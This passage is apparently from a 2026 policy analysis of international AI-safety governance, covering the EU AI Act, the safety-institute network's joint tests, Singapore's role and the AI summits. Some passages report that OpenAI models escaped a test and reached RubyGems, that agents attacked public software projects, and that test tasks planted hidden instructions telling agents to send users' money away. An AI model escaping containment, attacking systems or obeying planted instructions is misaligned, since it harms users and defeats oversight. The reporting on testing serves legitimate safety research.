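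Brussels has already applied the broader view at least once. It acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a report the Act required after the company's models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The failure also shows that a legal duty to report does not guarantee that officials will hear of an incident.

Even if the Commission investigates a company and wins, it still has to find a useful remedy. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company can say it has fixed the problem or has switched to a different model, in which case withdrawing the old one achieves little. Pandit would rather have regulators specify safeguards for future tests, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company has solved its safety problems.

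### Whether American trade pressure weakened the Act

In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Under a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus, they now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). The United States increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade issue, but that alone does not show that US pressure caused the delay.

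The recorded reasons for the delay are European. Christoph reports that when the Commission proposed it in November 2025, it tied the new dates to the readiness of technical standards and of the arrangements for checking compliance. The Next Web cites competitiveness as the reason for scaling back the Act and mentions American trade policy in the same sentence, but it gives no evidence that American pressure caused the change. An American demand for this particular delay, or a European official who cited American pressure as a reason for it, would be much better evidence.

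Other EU decisions also count against the theory. The EU kept the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, which fall heavily on American developers. It also made the AI Office responsible for AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, so companies such as OpenAI and Google now deal with the office on more of their products. If the EU were giving way to Washington, it would probably have relaxed these rules first. American complaints may still have strengthened the general case for deregulation in Brussels, but that influence would be difficult to trace.

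There is even less sign that trade pressure has held back enforcement. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation of Elon Musk's company X over its Grok chatbot under a different law, the Digital Services Act. It sent its first requests under the AI Act within a month of gaining the power to do so. It has not announced any fines under the new powers, but Christoph notes that its early cases under the Digital Services Act produced no fines in their first year either. Waiting until January to open the investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic would be little evidence of American influence, but dropping them as part of a trade deal would be strong evidence.

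### Protection that depends on a sale

The law protects the EU best against a company that stops cooperating. If OpenAI or Anthropic refused the Commission's requests, it would risk a fine and, eventually, its European sales. The law also gives the EU some protection if Washington and Beijing agree on common tests, because developers that ran those tests would still have to assess the risks that European law lists. The AI Office could therefore lose some influence over how the world tests AI but keep its authority over what companies do in Europe.

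Early access is less secure. The Next Web reports that the Commission can demand to evaluate a model before its release in the region. That may be correct if a company is about to sell the model in Europe and the Commission's lifecycle argument holds. But if the United States and China agreed to keep their most capable models at home, American companies would not offer those models to Europeans. The Act's strongest sanction is exclusion from the European market, which would not deter a company that didn't plan to sell its model there. The company would have more reason to cooperate if it wanted to sell a later version in Europe.

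For a model already on sale, neither the Commission's legal powers nor a British statute could cancel an American order. But if Washington made companies choose between obeying the order and obeying the Commission, American developers would lose European revenue. The size of its market therefore gives the EU some leverage that Britain lacks, but mainly over restrictions that last long enough to cause serious losses, and the June controls lasted only 18 days.

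The SI Dialogue has had no visible effect on the EU's position so far. ENISA got Mythos 5 two weeks before the Washington summit. The Commission sent its requests about the breaches after the summit and was still preparing investigations in December. Their outcome could matter more to the AI Office than anything the two powers have yet agreed. If the Commission establishes that its powers cover the testing of models that later go on sale, it will have a legal claim to information from before their release, when AISI has to rely on an invitation. If it loses, European law will protect access mainly to models the public can already use.

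## The international network of institutes and Singapore's part in it

Britain and the EU have each had to seek access to American models for themselves, whereas the ten members of the international network of safety institutes (the Network) compare testing methods and try them out together, mostly on models that anyone can download. A US-China agreement is therefore more likely to reduce the Network's influence than its access to models. American priorities shaped the Network's work before the SI Dialogue existed, and Singapore, one of its most active members, also works with Chinese bodies outside it.

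### Ten members, without China

The Network began with a statement of intent at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Digiworld's *Global leaders agree to launch international network of AI Safety Institutes* reported that ten countries and the EU promised to bring together their publicly backed institutes to advance the science of AI safety. Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, launched the Network at the same summit, and the members first met in San Francisco that November. By then the membership had changed slightly. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul, but CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) omits them from its list of initial members and includes Kenya.

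China did not sign the Seoul statement and had no national institute to send to San Francisco. Western governments were willing to discuss the subject with Beijing, since Britain had invited China to the Bletchley summit a year earlier and China had signed the declaration there. Joining would be harder now, because the American member wants the Network to counter "authoritarian influence". A few members blocked a change of name in 2025, so the United States could presumably block a new member.

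China's counterpart is the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, also known in English as the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its founders presented it as China's version of a safety institute at an event alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to a group of Chinese experts who wanted an institute of their own after seeing the British and American ones. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed for the role during 2024, and forming a coalition spared the government from choosing a winner. The network's listed contact details are at Tsinghua University.

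CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. It does not test models itself, though several of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). Some of their tests resemble AISI's, such as checks on whether a model would help someone make a dangerous chemical. Others look for answers that the Chinese government considers harmful to the country's image. Singer and colleagues found that the quality of this work was sometimes unclear.

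The association would fit poorly in the Network even if everyone wanted it to join. It could send respected scientists, but there is little sign that it could commit Chinese laboratories to joint tests or Chinese developers to cooperation. Foreign institutes that want practical work may do better to approach the association's members individually, as Singapore has done with CAICT.

### The joint tests

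The Network's most substantial work has been a series of joint tests, meant more to improve testing methods than to rate particular models.

| Test | Led by | Models | Tasks | American part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | One foundation model | Proof of concept | Joint leader |
| Second test, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking | None listed |
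| Third test, July 2025: leaks and fraud | Singapore | Two unnamed models, one closed and one open-weight | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | None listed |
| Third test, July 2025: hacking | UK | Two unnamed open models | 119 tasks from two benchmarks | CAISI's version of one benchmark |

The pilot was small. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), it was meant to begin working out how institutes in different countries could test a model together.

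Every member except the United States took part in the second test. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the part on languages. The institutes took about 700 English prompts from public datasets and translated them into nine languages, including French, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili. Many of the prompts were requests for help with violent crime, other crimes, breaches of privacy or theft of intellectual property. Others were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Singapore's institute ran the prompts on two open-weight models, and a third model judged whether each answer was acceptable. Speakers of each language then judged the same answers, and their verdict was used whenever they disagreed with the judging model.

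Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, in Mandarin and Japanese as well as Kiswahili, but stayed within about 10–15% of the English results. They were weakest against the tricks. In Malay, Telugu and several other languages, a model sometimes began with a warning but then gave partial instructions for the harmful act. An institute that tested only in English would have missed this. Translation also caused problems, because a prompt that kept its English names no longer read like something a Telugu speaker would type.

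This is a good example of work that middle powers can do and neither great power is likely to do for them. It has also had some influence on companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites the test in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a guide to testing models for weapons and cyber risks in several languages, though the citation doesn't show that any developer changed its tests.

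For the third test, the institutes moved from chatbots to agents, which can use tools such as email and file search. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports both halves of the test. In the half on leaks and fraud, some tasks were plainly criminal, while others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. All the tools were simulated, so the test could not harm anyone.

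The larger, closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller, open one passed 23%. In the second test, the best scores had reached about 99%. Agents are probably harder to make safe, but the comparison exaggerates the difference, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or, in some cases, by being unable to finish it. In English, agents failed to carry out roughly 30% of the harmless tasks, so their low pass rates were partly due to incompetence.

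The models used to judge the agents were unreliable. Depending on the language, one model's verdicts differed from the human verdicts on 15–36% of tasks and the other's on 23–41%, and both models were usually too lenient. When a task asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts, both models classified the request as harmless.

Human testers also disagreed with one another. They differed, for example, on whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it, and some were quicker to mark a case as impossible to assess. France's institute thought the instructions for the judging models were part of the problem, because they asked each model to work out the type of task, which the testers already knew. It wrote and tried a simpler version. South Korea's institute changed the agents' settings and found that larger models generally passed more often, while the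 amount of randomness in their answers made no significant difference.

In the half on hacking, AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the same tasks and each varied different settings. Most settings had little effect, and the choice of benchmark, the standard set of tasks, changed the success rate far more than the instructions or tools did. One model used up its computing allowance in about 81% of its failures on the harder benchmark, yet doubling the allowance barely improved its results. A year later AISI warned that tests with low computing budgets can make newer models look weaker than they are. Both findings can be right, because extra computing time may help a strong model but not a weak one. If so, the Network cannot set the right budget for a test permanently.

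The absence of American testers from the second and third tests appears to predate the Trump administration. The Network published the second test's first results on 10 February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office, so much of the work must have been done earlier. The United States also kept attending meetings, including one in Vancouver in July 2025, when the Network published the third test, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The other nine members could evidently run a useful programme without American testers, at least on models they could obtain without American help.

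### A new name and a first guide

At the Vancouver meeting, members discussed dropping "safety" from the Network's name, as Britain and the United States had done with their own institutes. Some members objected and the proposal failed, according to Kim Myung-joo, the head of South Korea's institute (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). Five months later, in San Diego, the members agreed to change the name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, responsible for turning shared lessons into written guidance. Kim explained the new name as a response to rapid advances in AI (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*). Calls for the change had come mainly from Britain.

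In February 2026 the network's members published eight points of agreement. Most are standard scientific advice, such as deciding in advance what a test is for, describing the method so that others can repeat it, and stating how uncertain the result is. The advice to test in different languages and cultures matches a main finding of the joint tests.

The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists five questions the members had not settled. The Singaporean and Canadian institutes later wrote their papers on two of them: how to test a whole AI system and how much to publish. Another is whether a test needs a "risk model", a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm. The answer affects what the institutes are for, because testers who don't need such a theory can measure a model's performance as easily for a company choosing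 software as for a government worried about attacks.

The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first full guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026). NAAIMES stands for the Network's new name. The guide explains how outside testers should choose existing tests and run them with automatic scoring. It recommends, for instance, checking a sample of the automatic scores against human judgement and being wary of tests whose questions may have been in the model's training data. France's institute added a paper on working with limited resources, which advises testers to ask first what decision a result could change and to start with light tests.

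The guide does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, or tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. The AI Security Institute's most important findings of 2026, including the attacks that agents launched on public software projects, came from these kinds of test. The Network explains, reasonably, that new testers will probably start with automated tests and need help with those first. The institute says that agents will get particular attention in the next round of guidance.

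### American pressure or a way to keep America in

American pressure could explain the new name and the modest guide. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part in the Network to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". CAISI also hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST notes that the consensus reached there reflects much of CAISI's own work. The July guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, which CAISI drafted.

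However, the evidence for pressure is circumstantial. Britain led the calls for a new name, and it had renamed its own institute four months before the Americans did. The guide also draws on British and Singaporean work. It directs testers to Inspect, the British software, and to Moonshot, a Singaporean equivalent, and uses a Singaporean handbook for testing applications.

Another possibility is that the network's technical remit kept the United States in it. An administration that rejects global governance of AI could easily have left a safety group, but it had less reason to leave one that improves measurement, because better measurement helps American companies sell their products abroad. In *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025), Kim said that cooperation remained strong despite changes in American policy. As the head of a member institute, he had good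 reason to play down any quarrel, but the United States hosted the network in San Diego and contributed to the February text, which supports his account.

The two explanations are compatible, since the other members could have guessed what Washington would tolerate without being told. The second accounts better for Britain's leading role. It also suggests that the members gave up fairly little, because the narrower remit does not stop any institute from doing more ambitious work at home.

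They also got limited benefits in return. Membership didn't protect the EU's promised access to Mythos in June 2026 or AISI's early access in September. CAISI is not known to have made either decision, so a good relationship with it doesn't guarantee protection from decisions made elsewhere in the American government.

A deal with China did not cause the narrowing either, since the Network changed its name five months before Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. A lasting détente could still affect the Network. CAISI justifies its participation partly by rivalry with authoritarian states, so it would have less reason to take part if that rivalry faded. But better relations could also make it possible to invite Chinese experts, and methods that Chinese laboratories had helped to write would be more likely to be widely adopted.

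### Singapore's institute and its research agenda

Singapore has already brought Chinese experts into its own projects. In 2024 it made a publicly funded research centre at Nanyang Technological University its safety institute. Singapore soon had an unusually large role for a country of its size. Besides helping to lead all three joint tests, it co-leads the Network's work on testing (Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore announces new AI safety initiatives*). Its government also signed an arrangement for the institute to cooperate with the EU's AI Office (EU Reporter's *EU and Singapore strengthen co-operation on AI safety*).

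In April 2025 Singapore invited AI scientists from several countries to agree on what safety research the world most needed. The result, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), covers research on how to build trustworthy systems, assess their risks and control them once they are in use. Its leading contributors included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and two Chinese experts from Tsinghua University, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin. Xue is also one of the main figures behind CnAISDA, which is not a member of the Network.

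A second meeting in May 2026 produced an updated agenda, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of leading developers and government safety institutes. The new version focuses more on autonomous agents and on how society can withstand AI misuse.

Research priorities are easier to agree on than tests, because nobody has to reveal a dangerous technique, hand over a model or fund the research. But the agenda shows that American and Chinese specialists can still agree on which technical problems matter, and an official preparing for the SI Dialogue could use it as a list of topics that both sides' scientists consider worth discussing.

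Singapore has also included China in practical testing. It organised a contest in which experts from China, India, Japan, South Korea and South-East Asia tried to break the safeguards of AI models in Asian languages (*Strengthening global AI safety*). In the 2026 contest, participants from 14 countries found that AI applications protected private data inconsistently and had inadequate safeguards in several languages. Such contests are a modest substitute for Chinese membership of the Network, since they let Chinese testers compare results with people from several of its members.

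### Comparing rules with Washington and Beijing

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which oversees Singapore's digital industry, handles much of the country's practical AI policy. In October 2026 it announced a guide to testing AI agents and a scheme to accredit private testing firms, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). IMDA also deals with the Chinese government, so Singapore's relations with China don't depend only on its safety institute.

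IMDA's best-known tool is AI Verify, a framework that companies can use to test their AI systems against principles such as safety and transparency. Singapore has mapped it to the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's voluntary guidance for American organisations, by matching the items in each that address the same issues. A company that has done the Singaporean tests can then see which American recommendations it has met and which remain.

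In November 2026 IMDA and CAICT completed a similar comparison of Singaporean and Chinese frameworks. *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both* (Yew, 2026) reports that the comparison could save companies in both markets from duplicating compliance work. The two countries' leaders welcomed it when they met in Beijing on 21 November. Three days earlier, IMDA had met China's internet regulator there to discuss AI standards and risks. The regulator's notice, *中国—新加坡人工智能治理交流会议在京举行* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2026), says only that they agreed to deepen cooperation.

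These comparisons fall well short of mutual recognition. IMDA cannot excuse a company from a Chinese requirement, and an American customer may still want its own tests. The comparisons also deal mainly with how ordinary businesses use AI, so a document that helps a bank satisfy two sets of rules may not help anyone decide whether a new model is too dangerous to release.

Singapore's work with China is nevertheless further along than anything the SI Dialogue has made public. Singapore and China have compared their frameworks in writing, while the United States and China have published no comparison of how they test models.

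### What Singapore's position depends on

Singapore can be a useful go-between partly because the United States and China don't trust each other. Companies and scientists from both countries can meet there without either government appearing to give way. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wants the country to stay open to American and Chinese technology, even as rivalry threatens to divide the world into competing systems. If Washington and Beijing compared tests directly and often, they would need Singapore less. Wong seems aware that Singapore could be left out of such arrangements. In November he warned against a "G3" world order after a summit between the United States, China and Russia.

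On 24 September, Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, told a forum on China that countries could find common ground on evaluating AI and reporting incidents (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). Trump and Xi met in Washington the same day, and by the end of the visit the United States and China had agreed on an incident channel with no role for Singapore.

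Severe hostility would probably do more harm, because either power could make Singapore choose, and Washington has the stronger means to do it. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* (2026) reported in November that new American rules require companies in Singapore to obtain licences for advanced chips. Two weeks later a senior State Department official, Jacob Helberg, praised Singapore's cooperation with the rules and said it could help shape a standard for trusted data centres (CNA, *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'*, 2026). So for now Washington appears to tolerate the work with CAICT while Singapore cooperates on chips. Beijing is also keen to continue. The day after Wong left China, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang was in Singapore offering closer cooperation on AI (People's Daily, *Chinese vice premier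 says China ready to strengthen AI, green development cooperation*, 2026).

Singapore brought American and Chinese scientists together in April 2025 without waiting for their governments to resume talks on AI. This was almost a year after the Geneva talks and more than a year before Trump and Xi revived them. The comparison with CAICT came after that revival, which may have made it easier. But Singapore and China had other reasons to cooperate, including negotiations on a better trade agreement, so the timing is weak evidence of the dialogue's effect.

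Demand for Singapore's comparisons comes from differences between American and Chinese rules, which would outlast a reconciliation. China would still require companies to register and test many models, and the United States would still rely mainly on voluntary guidance. A company selling in both markets would therefore need to know how the two sets of rules fit together. Singapore's role as a host for scientists is less secure, since American and Chinese experts could visit each other instead.

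An active US-China exchange on testing could even strengthen Singapore's institute if the two sides wanted a method that neither had written. The institute's work on agents and on safeguards in many languages is already public, and many people on both sides know its staff. In 2027 Singapore will chair ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, which will give it another place to promote that work. But neither power has said it will use Singapore's methods in the dialogue.

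## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi and after

Singapore brings scientists together, and other middle powers have convened governments. Between November 2023 and February 2026, Britain, South Korea, France and India hosted four international AI summits, and the United States and China sent delegations to all of them. The safety institutes gained much from the first two summits and very little from the last two. The summits are therefore a rough test of whether the institutes do better when both great powers take part.

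### Four summits in just over two years

Britain devoted the Bletchley Park summit to the dangers of the most advanced models. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of technology, and both China and the United States signed the declaration. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* reports that news of British and American institutes came up at the meeting. Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher, thought every country should have an institute but wanted them to work together in a network. The Network that other countries founded a year later left out China.

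On the second day, a smaller group of governments and the leading developers agreed that public bodies should test advanced models before and after release. China did not join. Access to models mattered more to the institutes than anything in the declaration.

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit. It produced the statement of intent that led to the Network, and 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish how they would handle severe risks. Chinese officials attended the ministers' session but signed neither of the governments' main texts.

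China Focus notes that President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety within hours of taking office in January 2025. At the Paris summit the following month, 61 countries and blocs, including China, signed a declaration that dealt mostly with making AI open, inclusive and sustainable. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government complained that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. Days later, Britain removed "safety" from its institute's name.

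India then focused the New Delhi summit on spreading the benefits of AI. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes this as a decisive shift away from "theoretical hazards", and describes India as presenting itself as a counterweight to the two leading states. Both states endorsed the declaration, which came out a day late. According to Fortune (2026), the week was stronger on investment than on binding commitments.

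Reports differ on how many countries and organisations endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. ThePrint (2026) counts 88 countries, but its list includes the EU and a UN agricultural fund, which explains why Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gives 86 countries and two international organisations. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91, presumably because others joined later.

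| Summit | Host | United States | China | Promise on safety | Gain for the institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | UK | Signed | Signed | To identify and study serious risks together | British and American institutes announced; developers agree to testing |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK | Signed | Attended, did not sign | 16 companies to publish safety plans | Agreement to form the Network |
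| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India | Attended, did not sign | Signed | General support for trustworthy AI | None known |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Signed | Signed | "Secure, trustworthy and robust" AI; voluntary projects | None known |

### What the record can show

Both great powers signed the declarations at Bletchley and New Delhi, but the two summits had opposite results for the institutes. Joint support from the great powers was clearly not enough to strengthen the institutes. A host that wants more governments to sign a declaration has to ask less of each, and New Delhi's many endorsers accepted no concrete commitments.

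American interest in the institutes fits the record better. Washington decided to found its own institute in the week of the Bletchley summit, and its Commerce Secretary launched the Network in Seoul. It had no such plans for Paris or New Delhi. The institutes gained nothing visible from either summit, so whether Washington signed made little difference. We can't tell from the record what happens when neither great power is interested, because both sent delegations to every summit.

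Four summits are too few to separate this explanation from several others. The British government changed in July 2024 and the US government in January 2025. France and India wanted investment from their summits more than Britain had. Governments can also found the first institutes and the first network only once, so later hosts had less to offer even if they were just as keen.

The summits may also get credit for decisions that governments would have made anyway. Britain had set up a £100 million AI taskforce months before Bletchley and later turned it into its AI safety institute. The summit gave ministers a deadline and a large audience, which can speed up a decision, but none of the four declarations gave any institute a budget. National governments still pay for almost all of the institutes' work.

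American and Chinese officials held their Geneva talks in May 2024, the same month as the Seoul summit, and the United States still helped found the Network. A modest bilateral dialogue evidently need not draw American support away from the institutes. But the Geneva talks achieved so little that they required little of anyone, and a more productive dialogue might require more.

### The International AI Safety Report

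The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific review, now called the International AI Safety Report. Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who later helped write the Singapore Consensus, leads it, and AISI provides the secretariat. The report summarises the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it creates and how well safeguards work, but makes no policy recommendations.

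An interim version of the report appeared just before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, before Paris, and the second in February 2026, before New Delhi. Neither France nor India had to approve the findings, so the report could stay on the same subject as the summits' agendas changed. A government could also send an expert to advise on the report without promising to act on the risks it described. The United States and China both nominated experts to the advisory panel for the first full edition.

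The institutes can use the report to reach governments that have no testers of their own. A finding from London or Singapore carries more weight in a third country once an international group of scientists has judged it sound. AISI also gains some influence by running the secretariat, though the scientists decide what to write.

Some evidence suggests that the report has affected the wider discussion. Tabassi and colleagues summarise a meeting of policy specialists who saw growing agreement about AI risks across international forums and partly credited this report and the first one from a UN scientific panel, which Bengio also co-chairs. Both reports cover biosecurity, disruption to jobs, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks. They also find gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a system, which is the work the institutes do. But people who attend such meetings are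 more likely than most officials to have read the reports.

China Focus argues that AI still has no equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Bengio's safety report does part of that job. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, which makes it awkward for them to reject the findings later. No government has to accept Bengio's report, so it is easier to publish but easier to ignore.

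Scientists have sometimes agreed on more when they met without governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a private series of meetings, have brought American and Chinese researchers together five times since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five "red lines", including AI systems that copy themselves without permission and the use of AI to develop weapons. No declaration from the four summits is as specific. Agreement was probably easier because the participants could not commit their governments.

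### Executives at the G7

The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, does not include China. France hosted its leaders at Évian from 15 to 17 June 2026 and, for the first time, invited AI executives. Tabassi and colleagues list their companies as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta, France's Mistral AI and several start-ups. The executives discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure with the leaders over a working lunch.

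The leaders' most detailed commitments on AI concerned children. They called for systems safe by design and suited to the user's age, and for joint action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They also wanted advanced economies to move from separate national rules towards a common framework. Incident sharing also came up in the discussions, three months before Washington proposed its channel to Beijing.

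The leaders' texts from Évian did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan began when it chaired the G7 in 2023. The process includes a voluntary code for developers and a system for reporting how they follow it. Ministers had updated the reporting system only a month before the summit. Companies can still report, but the leaders were no longer paying attention to an initiative the G7's leaders had once sponsored.

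The Évian summit also took place during the American export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which began three days before the leaders met and lasted almost two weeks after they left. France brought together the company, the government that had restricted it and several allies that had lost access, but none of those allies got an early exemption. The meeting may have contributed to the settlement on 30 June, but the known reasons for it are Anthropic's new filter and its offer to the US government.

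### The King's two meetings

King Charles III hosted AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland on 17 September 2026. The guests included leaders from OpenAI, Nvidia, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Gioino (2026) in *King Charles III holds court with AI’s biggest players*. The King warned them of "existential dangers". Stan (2026) reported in *We will not lose control of our destiny* that the meeting ended without commitments.

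Five days later, OpenAI and Anthropic launched the three models that the White House had reportedly asked them to hold back from AISI. Goodwill among the companies could not restore AISI's access, because the obstacle was in Washington. When AISI regained access in October, Narayan, the AI minister, credited the King's meeting in Scotland. He may be right that it helped British ministers and executives work together on the problem. But a minister has good reason to praise the King, and nobody has explained how the meeting changed American policy.

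The King received representatives of the same four companies again on 4 December, when the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that convenes American and European leaders, published ten principles that the participants had developed in confidential discussions. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that the principles demand that AI be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that humans stay in control of it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the principles important and said that safety and security research needed at least ten times the resources and talent.

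An institute could cite the principles to a company whose own representatives helped write them. The principles would be much more useful if they named someone to check whether developers follow them, but the published accounts mention no such arrangement. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI attributes the King's ability to convene the meetings partly to the glamour of royalty and partly to Britain's position as an AI pioneer that is not competing with the United States and China. Neither advantage gives Britain leverage over the attendees after the meetings end.

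### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from the Swiss communications office, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The summit's two priorities are prosperity for everyone and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of shaping it. The institutes can propose work for the summit at a series of preparatory events.

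The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, was more ambitious when he announced the Geneva summit in New Delhi. BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports that he promised a focus on international law and on rules everyone could accept, and urged smaller nations to organise so that a few major powers would not control AI governance. The official description from August mentions neither aim and leaves the framework open to new developments. Switzerland may just want flexibility, but broad themes also make it easier to attract Washington. The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028.

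### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both great powers, gives it a stronger platform than the summit series. In September, Andy Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). A day later, he announced an AI defence partnership with the United States at the UN (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). The White House's request to withhold models from AISI became public the following day.

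Burnham wants the leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office set out on 30 November:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

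The third would give the institutes a much clearer job than any of the four summit declarations did. Burnham is also offering AISI's expertise to other countries, which could increase its influence even if the compact failed.

In December, Krasodomski argued for Chatham House that Britain should use the G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against losing control of AI. The proposal depends on support from both the United States and China. That condition is hard to avoid, because most of the models come from American and Chinese companies, and neither government is likely to accept a serious limit that does not also bind its rival. The G20 also works by consensus, so either government could block a text.

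Chatham House was more pessimistic in March. It blamed the failure of AI governance on the main players' interests rather than a lack of foresight. It argued that the United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation, while middle powers fall further behind in capacity. A British presidency does not change those interests, though recent incidents may have made some governments more worried about losing control.

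A White House official said in September that the United States would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*). Britain could still ask for common testing standards, since the institutes already exist and it wouldn't need to propose a new body. But Trump has since repeated his opposition to global rules, and American officials might regard a standard backed by 20 leaders as one of those rules.

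The principle of human control should be the easiest part to agree on. Xi asked for it in Shenzhen, and Bessent says that both leaders accepted it for major military decisions. Independent checks on developers will be much harder to agree on, because they would open American and Chinese companies to outside inspection. A compact could therefore include human control, Burnham's central principle, but leave out independent checks, the part that matters most to AISI. The SI Dialogue might also complicate the guardrail on incidents if the two powers preferred to share warnings only with each other.

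Burnham's government apparently hopes to repeat Gordon Brown's success at the G20. Brown, the last British leader to chair the group, rallied wealthy countries behind tighter financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis. He could point to banks that had already failed, but AI has caused nothing comparable so far, so it is harder to persuade a reluctant government to accept costs.

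Enikos reports that Politico expects Britain to seek agreement on technical standards first, and the article's headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition could go ahead without one or both great powers. Its members could use the same tests and buy only from developers that passed them. It would not provide the global limits that Krasodomski wants, since a developer could still build and sell a dangerous model elsewhere.

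The plan carries a risk for AISI at home. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will pursue an international deal before introducing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight. If negotiations are slow, AISI will have to keep relying on developers' goodwill. American or Chinese reluctance would then delay the institute's legal powers, although Britain chose to wait for a deal.

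Money is less of a problem. The Prime Minister's Office cites a further £500 million in the Budget for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. AISI's share is unclear. The stated reasons for the spending are the danger of the technology and a recent attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry, which fit poorly with the idea that ministers now expect to rely on the SI Dialogue instead.

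### Agenda or guest list

Middle-power hosts have shaped the summits' agendas as well as their guest lists. Britain made dangerous models the main subject, and France and India made them a minor one. These choices affected the institutes, since it is hard to imagine a summit like New Delhi producing the statement on testing. But the change in American policy also drew attention away from dangerous models, so nobody can say how far a host focused on safety could have resisted that shift in 2025.

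A host has much less control over what the great powers do afterwards. France could seat Anthropic's executives near the American president without getting the company's model back, and the companies that visited the King in September could not promise AISI access against the White House's wishes. Britain will also be negotiating with a government that can interrupt AISI's work, which may make ministers careful about how hard they press for independent checks on American companies.

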